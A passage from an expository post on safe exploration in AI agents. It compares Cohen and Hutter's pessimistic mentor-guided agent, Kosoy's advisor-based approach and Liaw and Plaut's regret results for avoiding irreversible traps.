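Liaw and Plaut also prove that some such boundary is necessary. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that commits in the first round without considering how unfamiliar the situation is can have infinite expected regret. But if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can learn safely, and the agent faces the same problem as in the button example. They also point out that no loss in their model is permanent in the way Hell is, because a long enough horizon would make up for any loss.

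The loss budget of the conservative bandits wouldn't be enough here, because a single trial could cost more than the whole budget.

### Where to put the caution

These designs reflect a disagreement about where caution belongs. Cohen and Hutter put it in the decision rule. A mentor might not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions. A pessimistic agent avoids such a sequence because it is new, even if no one has recognized the danger. The agent also stays pessimistic after it has nearly stopped asking for help. Minimax regret offers no comparable protection, because an agent that follows it always has some chance of pressing the button if the possible harm is finite.

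Kosoy argues that no algorithm can avoid traps without prior knowledge about its environment. People already have this knowledge for any task they can do themselves, but much of it is intuitive and hard to write down, so the agent should learn it from a person. On this view, the agent can pursue reward as usual once something outside the decision rule has established which actions are safe. The Heaven and Hell example strongly supports the claim that avoiding traps requires prior knowledge, since maximin and minimax regret both fail there.

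In practice the two positions are closer than they seem. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. Kosoy's agent also applies a worst-case test, since a single remaining hypothesis can block an action, but only to judge whether the action is safe.

The difference matters in the two-arm bandit, where neither arm is a trap. If the advisor might play either arm in either state, Kosoy's agent can explore the unknown arm by itself. Cohen and Hutter's agent stays on the safe arm as long as the bad state remains plausible, unless its mentor tries the unknown arm. If the mentor never does, the agent may never learn whether that arm is better. Kosoy's approach is therefore better for learning when the hypotheses about the advisor are right, but if they are wrong, the agent may treat a trap as safe. Pessimism doesn't remove this problem, because Cohen and Hutter's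 theorem also requires the truth to be among the agent's models. Maximin in infra-Bayesianism addresses the parts of the world that an agent can't model, but *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* notes that this approach has no good account of traps either.

Both approaches also need something safe to fall back on. Abstaining isn't always safe, for example when a self-driving car is in fast traffic. Liaw and Plaut doubt that every AI system can have a human supervisor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use AI for applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.
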